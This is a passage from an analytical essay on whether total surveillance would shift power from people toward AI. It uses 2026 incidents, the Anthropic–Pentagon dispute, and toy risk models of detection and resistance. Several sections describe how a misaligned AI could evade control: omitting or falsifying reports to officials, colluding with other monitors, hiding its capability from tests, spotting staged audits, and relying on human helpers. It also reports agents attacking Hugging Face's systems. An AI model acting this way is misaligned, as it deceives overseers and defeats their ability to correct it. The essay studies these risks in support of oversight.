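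The known cases were probably also easier to detect than the unknown ones. Agents in OpenAI's earlier tests crashed the service that hosted their message board, and most of the roughly 17,600 actions investigators recovered from the attack on Hugging Face failed. An agent that succeeded on its first attempt and then stopped would have left much less for a watcher to notice.

Discovery times have a similar bias. Any June break-in discovered by late September was discovered in less than four months. If some June break-ins take a year to discover, they won't appear in anyone's figures until 2027, and until then the average delay will look too short. OpenAI found the Medicare case by reviewing old records, partly in response to a different incident. Companies that haven't reviewed theirs may have similar incidents they don't know about.

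Companies may have found some incidents and chosen not to disclose them. Knowing about those incidents would weaken premise 4, but incidents that nobody has discovered would strengthen it. Outsiders can't tell how many there are of each.

One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last we will get. If later systems become better at avoiding notice, the number of known incidents could fall while the actual number rises. A year without known incidents would then be hard to interpret, because the systems might have behaved well or might have concealed what they did.

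There is a way to estimate how many incidents are missing, which biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. Suppose two independent reviews look for AI incidents over the same period. One finds 10, the other finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The review that found 10 caught 4 of the other's 8, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If 10 is half, the total is 20:

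*N* ≈ (10 × 8) / 4 = 20.

Together, the two lists contain 14 different incidents, which leaves about six that neither review found. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of three incidents would have put the total at about 27, and an overlap of five at 16.

A bigger problem is that both reviews may miss the same incidents. Suppose there were 40 incidents, but 20 left no trace in any log that either review consulted. The reviews would still find 10 and 8 of the visible incidents, with 4 in common, and the estimate would still be 20. Some visible incidents are also easier to find than others. Both lists will tend to include the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. (Reviews that searched in different places would overlap too little, and the estimate would be too high.) AI concealment can hide incidents from both reviews, because an agent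 that evades one company's software may well evade another's.

The investigations of the Hugging Face attack would not count as independent. METR worked from transcripts that OpenAI gave it. There was far too much to read in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that took part in the attack, to search them. Hugging Face recovered its own logs, but OpenAI contributed to its final account. METR now wants companies to track incidents systematically and outside researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. If those researchers could also search a company's records themselves, they would produce the second list that this kind of estimate needs.

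## Who reads the surveillance data when AI runs the system

METR's investigators used AI to search the records of the Hugging Face attack. The operator of a total surveillance system would depend on AI far more, because no staff could listen to a whole country. The effect of the surveillance would then depend heavily on whom the AI serves, which premise 3 leaves open.

Suppose eight engineers maintain a powerful AI system and have found signs that it is deceiving its developers. They meet after work to discuss shutting it down. All eight wear Bostrom's freedom tags, so the surveillance system records every word.

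### Accountable people with reliable AI

If an elected government runs the surveillance system under laws that courts enforce, and the AI that reads the recordings reports accurately, the engineers may have little to fear. Discussing a shutdown is legal, so the AI might report nothing, and they could go on meeting. Or the law might require a report whenever people who maintain a powerful AI system express serious doubts about it. An official would then learn that eight well-informed engineers suspect the system of deception, and she could send inspectors the next morning. The engineers might have been too timid to go to her themselves. Surveillance would have made people more able to act against AI, even though the engineers lost their privacy.

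Good laws may not be enough. If the government uses the suspect system for tax collection or air defense, even honest officials could come to see the engineers as a nuisance. An official might mention the meeting to the engineers' employer, who could legally move all eight to other work.

The engineers also have to trust the operator before they will meet. An engineer who would stay home at a one-in-ten risk of losing her career has to be more than 90 percent sure that nobody will punish her. She can't inspect the software, so she can't tell an honest system from a dishonest one. A chilling effect could therefore persist for some time under an operator that had never punished anyone, though it would probably weaken as people saw that nothing happened to those who spoke freely.

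### A small group with loyal AI

Even dictators need soldiers to obey, civil servants to come to work and somebody to read the files, and any of these people may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check on power in three ways. A head of state or the chief executive of an AI company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Somebody could make AI systems secretly loyal, so that they appeared to serve a government or an army while working for someone else. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

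If such a group ran the surveillance system, its AI would report the engineers' meeting within seconds, and only to the group. No human analyst would hear the recording and have second thoughts, or warn a friend who knew one of the eight. The group could have the engineers arrested that evening. Their colleagues might go on strike, but Forethought points out that strikes may have little effect once AI can do the strikers' work.

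If the AI systems had secret loyalties, officials might not know they were working for such a group. Forethought describes how an executive could order the AI systems that do his company's research to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation could pass that loyalty on to its successors, and a government could eventually buy one of them. The official in charge of surveillance would then receive an ordinary daily report that didn't mention the engineers, while the executive received a transcript of their meeting.

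These are conjectures about AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published them. The paper illustrates them with invented scenarios and doesn't estimate how likely they are. Most of the military AI coups it describes require armies to have widely deployed autonomous weapons. Surveillance requires less, since existing software could replace most of the analysts. Replacing the police who make the arrests would be much harder. Until they are replaced, a group with perfect information still needs people willing to act on it, as East Germany's leaders did in Leipzig.

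In this case power shifts to a few people rather than to AI, so the asymmetry claim doesn't directly apply. But the engineers may have been right about the system they wanted to shut down. If it was the group's own AI, the group has silenced the people most likely to discover that it isn't loyal. Forethought briefly considers the possibility that leaders could stage a coup with AI that only seems to obey them and later takes power from them.

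### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, gives some evidence of how much governments want such systems. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

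In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to a court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He later gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept similar terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. The company said it supported lawful foreign intelligence work but considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values.

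Hegseth replied that mass domestic surveillance was already illegal, according to an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026). If so, Anthropic's restriction would not have stopped the Pentagon from doing anything legal. But Anthropic argued, as quoted in the same piece, that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a full picture of everyone's life. Anthropic also said that the Pentagon's revised contract language had "made virtually no progress" on preventing such surveillance, according to Fortune (2026).

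The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered its products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work. It relied on two laws, and courts ruled differently on each. On August 27, a federal judge in California set aside the designation under one law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She also found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that filed briefs supporting the company. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the law's sense of the word, by training it not to perform certain tasks.

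Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The Pentagon did not wait for the courts and had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology by June, according to MeriTalk. The California ruling doesn't require it to resume using that technology.

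This shows that the Pentagon wanted powerful AI without limits set by the supplier, and was willing to punish a supplier that insisted on them. It doesn't show that the Pentagon was planning to watch every American. A respectable reason for rejecting such limits is that voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. Anthropic itself accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

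Still, a supplier's refusal checks an operator much as an analyst's refusal does, and this check did not work well. Fortune noted that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that the appeals ruling could discourage developers from limiting how customers use their technology. Forethought's first defense against coups is to build AI that refuses to help with them and to write that refusal into government contracts. If the majority's reasoning stands, training AI to refuse may give the government grounds to exclude the supplier.

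### A misaligned AI between officials and the recordings

Even if nobody stages a coup or secretly controls the AI, people could lose control of what they learn from the surveillance system. Suppose officials are nominally in charge, but a misaligned AI reads the recordings and writes their daily briefing. The AI would learn of the engineers' meeting before the officials, who might never hear of it. If the AI leaves the meeting out of the briefing, the officials have no reason to look for the recording. The AI could then reassign the engineers or move itself beyond their reach.

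It could also misreport the meeting, for example by telling the officials that the eight are planning to steal company secrets and attaching a real recording of them agreeing to keep their plans quiet. The police would arrest them in good faith. Officials who would never knowingly take orders from an AI would be serving its goals because they believed its report.

The AI doesn't have to hide from the surveillance system to do any of this. A company can closely watch an AI in its own data center if somebody reads the logs, but it loses that advantage when the reader is the AI itself or another AI that cooperates with it. Even if the cameras and logs recorded everything the AI did, the officials wouldn't find out. Buterin's warning that somebody could subvert a defense run from the top applies especially strongly here, because the AI wouldn't have to break into anything.

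However, the AI would control only what officials learned from the system. They would still notice a power cut or an empty bank account, and an engineer's husband might go to a newspaper to ask why she had been arrested. The AI's false reports would also have to agree with one another and with whatever people could check for themselves. A private meeting would be among the easiest things to lie about, because few people would have been there to contradict the report.

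*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a trend, which it calls handoff, that could make such a situation more likely. AI companies are gradually delegating research to AI agents, along with the review of other agents' work and, eventually, the decisions. People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, but AI already does most of the reviewing. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them.

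The figure of 50 comes from Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 and concerns the monitoring of AI agents, not people. It counts the cases that reach specialist safety reviewers after software has filtered the flags and AI has summarized them. It doesn't include the engineers who review an agent's work as part of their own jobs. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, which would mean that the specialists see about one in every one to two million. They inferred the number of transcripts from the rate at which the monitors raise flags, and the figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

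By the earlier estimate, East Germans would have produced nearly 60 million hours of conversation a week. If officials listened to the same share of those hours as Anthropic's specialists see of the transcripts, they would hear between 30 and 60 hours, about what one or two people can listen to in a working week. If AI chose those hours, the officials would have almost no independent knowledge of what their system was recording.

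An official who relies on the AI's summary may also defer to its judgment. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favor one option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agent's influence. But the officials in the example are in a weaker position than the participants because they may never learn that there was an alternative.

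Filters can keep information from people even when no AI is misaligned. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's software from blocking dangerous requests by contractors. It also stopped the software from logging the requests or passing them to reviewers, who therefore saw nothing unusual. Anthropic could find the missed requests later because it still had the raw transcripts, which it gave to one of its Claude models to search. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. An operator whose AI could alter the raw recordings could not have done this.

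It is also hard to know in advance whether the AI reading the data is reliable. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary AI models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. An elected government might therefore have full documentation that its AI was reliable and still be in the same position as the officials who receive false briefings.

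### Several readers and human auditors

One remedy is to give the recordings to several AI systems from different companies and compare their reports. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. The comparison would expose a misaligned AI that left out the engineers' meeting, unless all the others left it out too.

If three AI readers each fail to report 10 percent of important events, and their failures are independent, all three will fail to report the same event only 0.1 percent of the time. But the failures may not be independent, because the readers may have learned from much of the same text, by similar methods, and some may have learned from one another's output. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*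 (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about institutions that rely on shared models, whose failures may occur together. The paper's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

Even a small overlap makes a large difference. Let *s* be the share of events that every reader misses for the same reason, *r* the chance that a given reader misses one of the remaining events, and *k* the number of readers. The chance that all of them miss an event is

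*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*ᵏ.

If *s* is 5 percent and each reader still misses 10 percent overall, three readers together miss slightly more than 5 percent, about 50 times as much as three independent readers would. A hundred readers would also miss about 5 percent, because adding readers doesn't reduce *s*.

The objection that similarly trained AIs will fail together is strongest when the failures are accidental. If a misaligned AI deliberately leaves something out, another AI will leave it out too only if it has a reason to. Two systems with the same training might share unwanted goals that give them the same reason. Systems with different goals might gain more by exposing each other, although they might also agree to cooperate. Several AI readers from different developers are therefore much better than one, but we can't know how much better without measuring how often they fail together.

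People would also have to settle the disagreements. If two AI readers disagreed about 1 percent of East Germany's conversations, people would have about 600,000 hours of recordings to check each week. That would take 15,000 full-time workers, far fewer than the Stasi employed. A state could afford this, but it would be tempted to save money by having a third AI decide.

Human auditors could instead review raw recordings that no AI had selected, but a small random sample wouldn't help much. If an AI hid 1,000 of the 100 million transcripts produced each week, auditors who read 50 at random each week would find a hidden one about once every 38 years. Planting cases and checking whether the AI reported them would be more efficient. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American airport security already tests its screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray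 displays. No AI company has published a comparable test of the people who review what its monitors flag.

To test the surveillance system, auditors could ask engineers to stage meetings about a shutdown. If the AI left one in ten such meetings out of its reports, auditors would have a 96 percent chance of catching it with 30 staged meetings. But an AI that recognized the staged meetings could report those and omit the real ones.

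Outside auditors who could ask for Anthropic's records have already proved useful, once partly by luck. The company had searched its records for tests in which its agents had reached the internet, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the set in August while collecting files for METR, and it contained another incident, from January. METR (2026) also sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic for several weeks and test its monitoring. The researcher found weaknesses that METR judged very hard for current models to exploit.

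Auditors of a total surveillance system would wear freedom tags too, so the AI they were auditing would hear them decide which engineers to ask, what the engineers should say and when to hold the meetings. METR did not have this problem. The auditors could test the AI by surprise only if they had somewhere to talk that it couldn't hear.

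## When surveillance shifts power toward AI

Auditors have less power over an AI if they can't talk without it hearing them, even if the AI never tries to take over. Premise 5 is only that people lose more than AI does, so relative power shifts toward AI. That surveillance makes a takeover more likely is a separate claim, and either could be true without the other.

### Losing ground without a takeover

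Relative power here means each side's capacity to get its way against the other, though other writers use "power" differently. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a leading theorem about power-seeking AI defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an AI might want even if it only wished to help people. Chin and colleagues report the philosopher Adam Bales's view that AI could disempower people by actively exercising power over them, undermining their ability to get what they want, or playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. Much of this disempowerment could fall well short of a catastrophe or a takeover, because people might still be able to reverse it.

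A model from the study of war shows why relative power matters even if nobody takes over. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) imagines people and AI either dividing some resources or fighting over all of them, and defines power as the chance of winning. Suppose each side has a 50 percent chance and a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 percent of the original resources from fighting, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives people between 40 and 60 percent.

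If surveillance cuts people's chance of winning to 30 percent, fighting is worth 24 percent of the total to them and 56 percent to the AI, so people have to settle for a share between 24 and 44 percent. They will probably end up with less, even if no war breaks out and no AI seizes anything. The model assumes that both sides know the odds and keep their promises, which Goldstein doubts.

### A model of one attempt

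Let *e* be the chance that a takeover attempt goes undetected, and *f* the chance that people then fail to stop it. Assuming for now that people stop every attempt they detect, the risk per attempt is *e* × *f*. The numbers below are invented to show how the model works. The incidents of 2026 are only loose evidence about *e*, as is the history of protest about *f*, because it concerns human governments.

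Without surveillance, let *e* be 0.5 and *f* be 0.6, for a risk of 0.30. Suppose surveillance raises *f* to 0.9, because people can no longer organize in secret. It then reduces the risk only if it also pushes *e* below 0.33. If *e* falls to 0.30, the risk is 0.27, a slight improvement. If *e* falls only to 0.45, the risk rises to 0.405. In general, with 0 for a world without surveillance and 1 for a world with it, surveillance lowers the risk per attempt if

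*e*₁ / *e*₀ < *f*₀ / *f*₁.

In the case where the risk falls to 0.27, people's chance of stopping an undetected attempt drops from 0.4 to 0.1, a quarter of what it was. The AI's chance of going unnoticed drops from 0.5 to 0.3, 60 percent of what it was. If we measure the two sides' capacities this way, people have lost proportionally more and the asymmetry claim is true, even though a takeover has become slightly less likely.

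In this model, there is also a limit to how much harm surveillance can do, because *f* can't exceed 1. If *f* starts at 0.6, surveillance can raise the risk by at most two thirds. If people would fail 95 percent of the time anyway, it can raise the risk by only about 5 percent. The risk can rise much more if free people would nearly always stop an AI. If surveillance raised *f* from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, it would have to cut *e* by more than four fifths to be worthwhile. So the more optimistic people are about human resistance, the more the argument against surveillance should appeal to them.

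The model describes a single attempt, but Bostrom and Karnofsky want monitoring largely to reduce the number of attempts. Suppose there would be two independent attempts without surveillance and one with it. If each of the two has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for the single attempt under surveillance. Surveillance could thus make people safer overall even if it makes each attempt more dangerous. But if there are fewer attempts because an AI is waiting for a better moment, *e* and *f* may both be higher when it acts.

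### After the alarm

The assumption that people stop whatever they detect is plainly too generous. OpenAI's staff looked into an alarm about their agents on June 27 and let the tests continue. Let *d* be the chance that people fail to stop an attempt even though they have detected it. The risk becomes

*ef* + (1 − *e*)*d*.

If *d* is 0.1 with or without surveillance, the risk without surveillance is 0.35. With surveillance, if *e* is 0.30 and *f* is 0.9, the risk is 0.34, so most of the small benefit is gone. If surveillance also raises *d* to 0.2, the risk with it is 0.41, and people would be safer without it.

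Surveillance could move *d* in either direction. An operator that constantly watches everything might respond faster than a government that has to piece reports together. But if the operator hesitates, or an AI has captured its system, nobody else is ready to act, because surveillance has kept other groups from forming. People who can organize freely can act even when officials see the danger and do nothing.

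People may also detect an attack without knowing who is behind it, as Hugging Face did. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise, run four times with different participants, in which people played the American president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because the answer would shape how other countries responded. The Panopticon might help with this, because if recordings of everyone in a country showed nobody preparing the attack, investigators would have some reason to suspect an AI, or at least someone abroad.

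Detection can also come too late. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control. If an operator discovers the AI a day after it has taken control of the power grid, *d* may already be close to 1.

### The middle range

Perhaps the best objection to the whole argument is that it applies to hardly any AI. An AI clever enough to evade total surveillance might also be able to defeat people even if they could organize freely, and in that case they would lose nothing by giving up their privacy. A weaker AI would be caught, so surveillance would make people safer. The asymmetry would matter only for an AI that could evade surveillance but that a free population could still stop.

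Goldstein limits his analysis of war in much the same way. He argues that much weaker systems would pose little risk, and that with much stronger ones there would be no strategy to study, just as there is none in a human's dealings with an anthill. He calls the range between them a wide middle. The table gives invented numbers for three AI systems.

| AI system | *e* without → with surveillance | *f* without → with surveillance | Risk without → with surveillance |
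|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.20 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.50 | 0.02 → 0.01 |
| Middling | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.30 → 0.41 |
| Very strong | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.93 → 0.90 |

Surveillance halves the small risk from the weak system, makes the middling system about a third more dangerous, and hardly affects the outcome with the very strong one. The objection is right about this pattern, but how much it weakens the argument depends on how wide the middle range is and how long AI stays in it.

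At the lower end, the objection depends on a weak AI being caught. That is plausible if the system watches computers as closely as people, but the Panopticon watches people and might miss even agents like OpenAI's. Suppose surveillance lowers the weak AI's *e* only from 0.20 to 0.18, while people still lose their ability to organize. The risk then rises from 0.02 to 0.09, which is still fairly small but more than four times what it was. The middle range therefore starts lower if surveillance focuses on people rather than computers.

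At the upper end, the objection assumes that an AI that can hide can also win. These are different abilities. An AI might keep its plans from everyone and still need people to repair its chips and run its power stations. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a way to think about this. People have leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them if it needs what they supply or if they can make conflict costly for it. Let *θ* be the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without people, and *γ* the cost they could impose on it, as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources. Let *x* be the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. In the model, such an AI will accept a bargain that leaves people better off than they were before AI only if

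*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*.

Suppose *x* is 0.2 and surveillance, by preventing people from organizing, cuts *γ* from 0.15 to 0.05. An AI that would keep half its productivity without people (*θ* = 0.5) still has good reason to bargain, since people's leverage falls only from 0.65 to 0.55. If *θ* is 0.9, their leverage falls from 0.25 to 0.15, which is below *x*, so the AI no longer has good reason to bargain. If an AI needs nobody and is so productive that people could reduce its output by only 2 percent, their leverage is too small even without surveillance. Surveillance again matters only in an intermediate range, but here the upper end of that range depends on how long AI needs people rather than on how intelligent it is.

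The range may also extend lower than these numbers. Mohseni shows that dependence gives people leverage only if the AI can't get the same thing from somebody else. If several identical groups could each supply what it needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. The groups can avoid this by forming a coalition that controls the supply jointly. Surveillance that prevented such a coalition would take away much of people's leverage, even over an AI that still needed them completely.

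*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that people could restrain even an AI they were too weak to fight or flee. If they threatened to produce only enough to live on, theft would become unprofitable, and a patient AI would pay them in advance instead. Presumably the threat works only if a great many people would carry it out together, since a farmer who makes it alone is easy to punish. They could organize openly, as a union does, but only while the AI had no way to punish the organizers.

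### How long the middle might last

*The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long. An AI can be given ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, while evolution had no such easy way to enlarge the human brain. Suppose the middle range covers a sixteenfold increase in capability, on some scale that tracks the ability to win a conflict with people. AI would pass through the range in two years if its capability doubled every six months, or in eight years if it doubled every two years. In the two-year case, a surveillance system that took a decade to build might have little effect on the outcome unless it was finished before AI entered the range.

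A short middle range could still contain many attempts. Goldstein expects AI's power to grow quickly and sometimes in jumps, and sudden shifts in power make war more likely. The side losing power has a reason to attack while it still can, and the side gaining power may strike first to prevent this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* describes the same danger, in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand, AI anticipates that they may shut it down, and both have an incentive to move first even if both would prefer to cooperate. Surveillance might therefore do the most harm in the same years that people most need to plan a shutdown without the AI knowing.

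*The Problem* also predicts that weak AI systems will combine subhuman and superhuman skills. If so, capability isn't a single scale with a middle range. An AI could be far better than people at hiding in computer networks and far worse at running a mine, which would put it in the range where surveillance shifts power toward AI. A system with the opposite strengths would never be in that range.

In principle people could run the Panopticon while AI was weak and switch it off when AI entered the middle range, but they would have to know when that happened. Mohseni models people who would halt a highly capable AI if they recognized one. If such an AI loses less by hiding its capability than it expects to gain by continuing to run, and highly capable AIs are not too common, then every highly capable AI in the model hides its capability, whether or not it is misaligned. Capability tests would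 then be least informative when people most needed them. The result holds only if the AI understands what the tests are for and values continuing to run.

### Helpers who wear tags

An AI that needs human helpers is easier to catch under the Panopticon, because the helpers wear tags even though the AI doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives several reasons why people might deliberately help an AI escape control. Some might do it out of malice, and some because they think people should have less control over AI. Others who have become emotionally attached to an AI system might want to remove its restrictions for ethical reasons. Nobody knows how many such people there are or whether they would be in a position to help.

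Suppose surveillance has no effect on the AI itself, which has a 50 percent chance of going unnoticed either way. But each helper has a 2 percent chance of exposing the attempt without surveillance and a 10 percent chance with it. If the AI has *h* helpers and they fail independently, then

*e*₀ = 0.5 × 0.98ʰ and *e*₁ = 0.5 × 0.90ʰ.

Suppose, as before, that surveillance raises *f* from 0.6 to 0.9. With no helpers, the risk rises from 0.30 to 0.45. With four, it rises from about 0.28 to 0.30. With five, it is about 0.27 either way, though very slightly lower with surveillance. With ten, surveillance lowers it from about 0.25 to 0.16. On these numbers, tagging everyone starts to make sense once an AI has about five helpers.

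The best argument for the Panopticon as a defense against AI is probably that an AI would need human helpers, and the Panopticon is good at watching people. But the number of helpers an AI needs should fall as robots improve. A helper who doesn't know he is working for an AI has nothing to hide, so he may look like anyone else doing a job. The most useful helper would be someone who works for the Panopticon's operator, and the system might not report him.

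### Losing leverage in plain sight

Everything above concerns an attempt that somebody could in principle detect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently without any such attempt. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and obedience. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI took over most work, every government might be in that position.

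Power can shift toward AI without any AI plotting it. Companies replace workers and governments automate their armies because their rivals are doing the same. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* similarly predicts that people will hand over control of important systems willingly and even enthusiastically. Mohseni mentions the horses and mules of the United States. Most of them disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them, though nobody had conspired against them.

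Surveillance can't detect a plot that doesn't exist, so in this case *e* is effectively 1 with or without it. It can change only *f*, the chance that people fail to reverse what is happening. If surveillance makes reversal harder, it raises the risk with no compensating benefit. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI could predict and prevent unrest before it put pressure on the government, which would remove protest and revolution as checks on power. They also warn that using one institution to protect people from another may only make them dependent on the protector. A government that watches everyone to protect them from AI would be an example, particularly if it no longer needed their taxes.

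*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for what they leave out. It describes one in which AI systems come to run society without people ever challenging them, which raises the question of why people wouldn't. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that a state that tried to resist would be at a disadvantage against other states. Surveillance might also make people afraid to object. But they could oppose automation without planning in secret, for example by campaigning for a law against it, and the change would show up in public statistics. Kulveit and colleagues point out that labor's share of American output has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, so a large fall would be hard to miss.

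Under the test Sienicki and Sienicki propose, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Automation may cause the loss, but even a government that depends very little on its citizens has to worry about what they might do together. Surveillance could remove that worry, along with the citizens' means of regaining influence.

### Whose side other AIs would take

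Much depends on whether AI systems act as one side. If several misaligned AI systems exist, they might cooperate against people, or one of them might gain more by helping people against the rest.

AI systems may have similar training and a common interest in avoiding human control, and they can probably find some way to communicate, so they might work together against people. But any of them could betray the others. People can reward an AI that does with property or a contract that courts will enforce, while an AI that is already breaking the law to seize power gives its partners little reason to trust its promises. However, an AI that wants as many resources as possible may find what people offer too small. And when very capable AI systems accuse one another, people may not be able to tell which is lying.

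*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents in competitive games entered secret alliances that gave them an advantage over the other players, even though the offer of a secret tool stated that it was unfair to the others. This shows that some current agents will collude without anyone ordering them to, but the paper leaves for future work the question of whether they would side with people or against them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that early advanced systems may be little better than people at sharing information credibly and keeping commitments, so an alliance among them is far from certain. Goldstein thinks AI systems might eventually pool money, punish members who broke their rules and set up something like a government, but he also argues that they could fight people without one, as guerrillas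 do.

The claim that surveillance constrains people more than AI is much weaker if some capable AI systems are reliably on people's side. People could then act against a hostile AI with the help of systems that don't wear tracking tags or need a private place to plan. Karnofsky's hope that safe AI will help contain dangerous AI depends on having such systems. But an AI that wanted to warn people about hostile systems would have to do so without those systems finding out. If AI reads the surveillance data, one of the hostile systems may learn of the warning first.

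Mohseni's model shows how much could depend on numbers. Suppose aligned AI systems leave 20 percent of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything and therefore grow faster unless somebody punishes them. The monitors are themselves drawn from the AI population, and only the aligned ones report anything. If all of them were aligned, a misaligned system would expect to lose half its resources. The expected loss shrinks as misaligned systems spread among the monitors, and it falls to 20 percent when they make up

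1 − 0.2 / 0.5 = 60 percent

of the population. Below that level the misaligned systems die out. Above it they take over, even if the surveillance system records everything they do, because too few of the monitors will report it.

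## Surveillance designs that would bind AI more than people

Bostrom's Panopticon makes it hard for people to organize because it records them. Surveillance aimed at something other than people might make an AI easier to catch without this effect. In the earlier model, the risk from a takeover attempt was 0.30 before a Panopticon was added. A Panopticon that made an AI slightly easier to notice but kept people from organizing raised it to 0.405. A system that made the AI equally easy to notice but left people free to organize would lower it to 0.27.

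### Watching chips instead of people

Compute monitoring means tracking the chips and data centers on which advanced AI runs. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose that governments build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development whenever they decide to. Barnett and Scher want to control chips because they are detectable in large numbers and easy to count, and only a few companies can make them.

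MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training an AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller training runs would need no permission. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. In a shorter version for a 2026 conference, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that 16 such chips cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

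The limit on unmonitored chips backs up the limit on training. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so to reach the banned amount, 16 of them would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years at full speed.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks for inspectors: keeping monitored facilities from violating the agreement, making sure new chips go only to those facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden. Monitored facilities are the easiest to control, since inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. New chips are fairly easy to follow because TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors and ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

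Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a facility with 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, which draws about 10 megawatts, is still mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide it. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every facility above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 100 chips fits inside a shipping container. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. They could not rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. However, the 10,000-chip threshold for detecting unhidden facilities comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

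Small sites can also be dangerous together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each will be able to do the work of one with 100,000. If splitting the work this way cost 30 percent more, a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it.

### When chips are no longer enough

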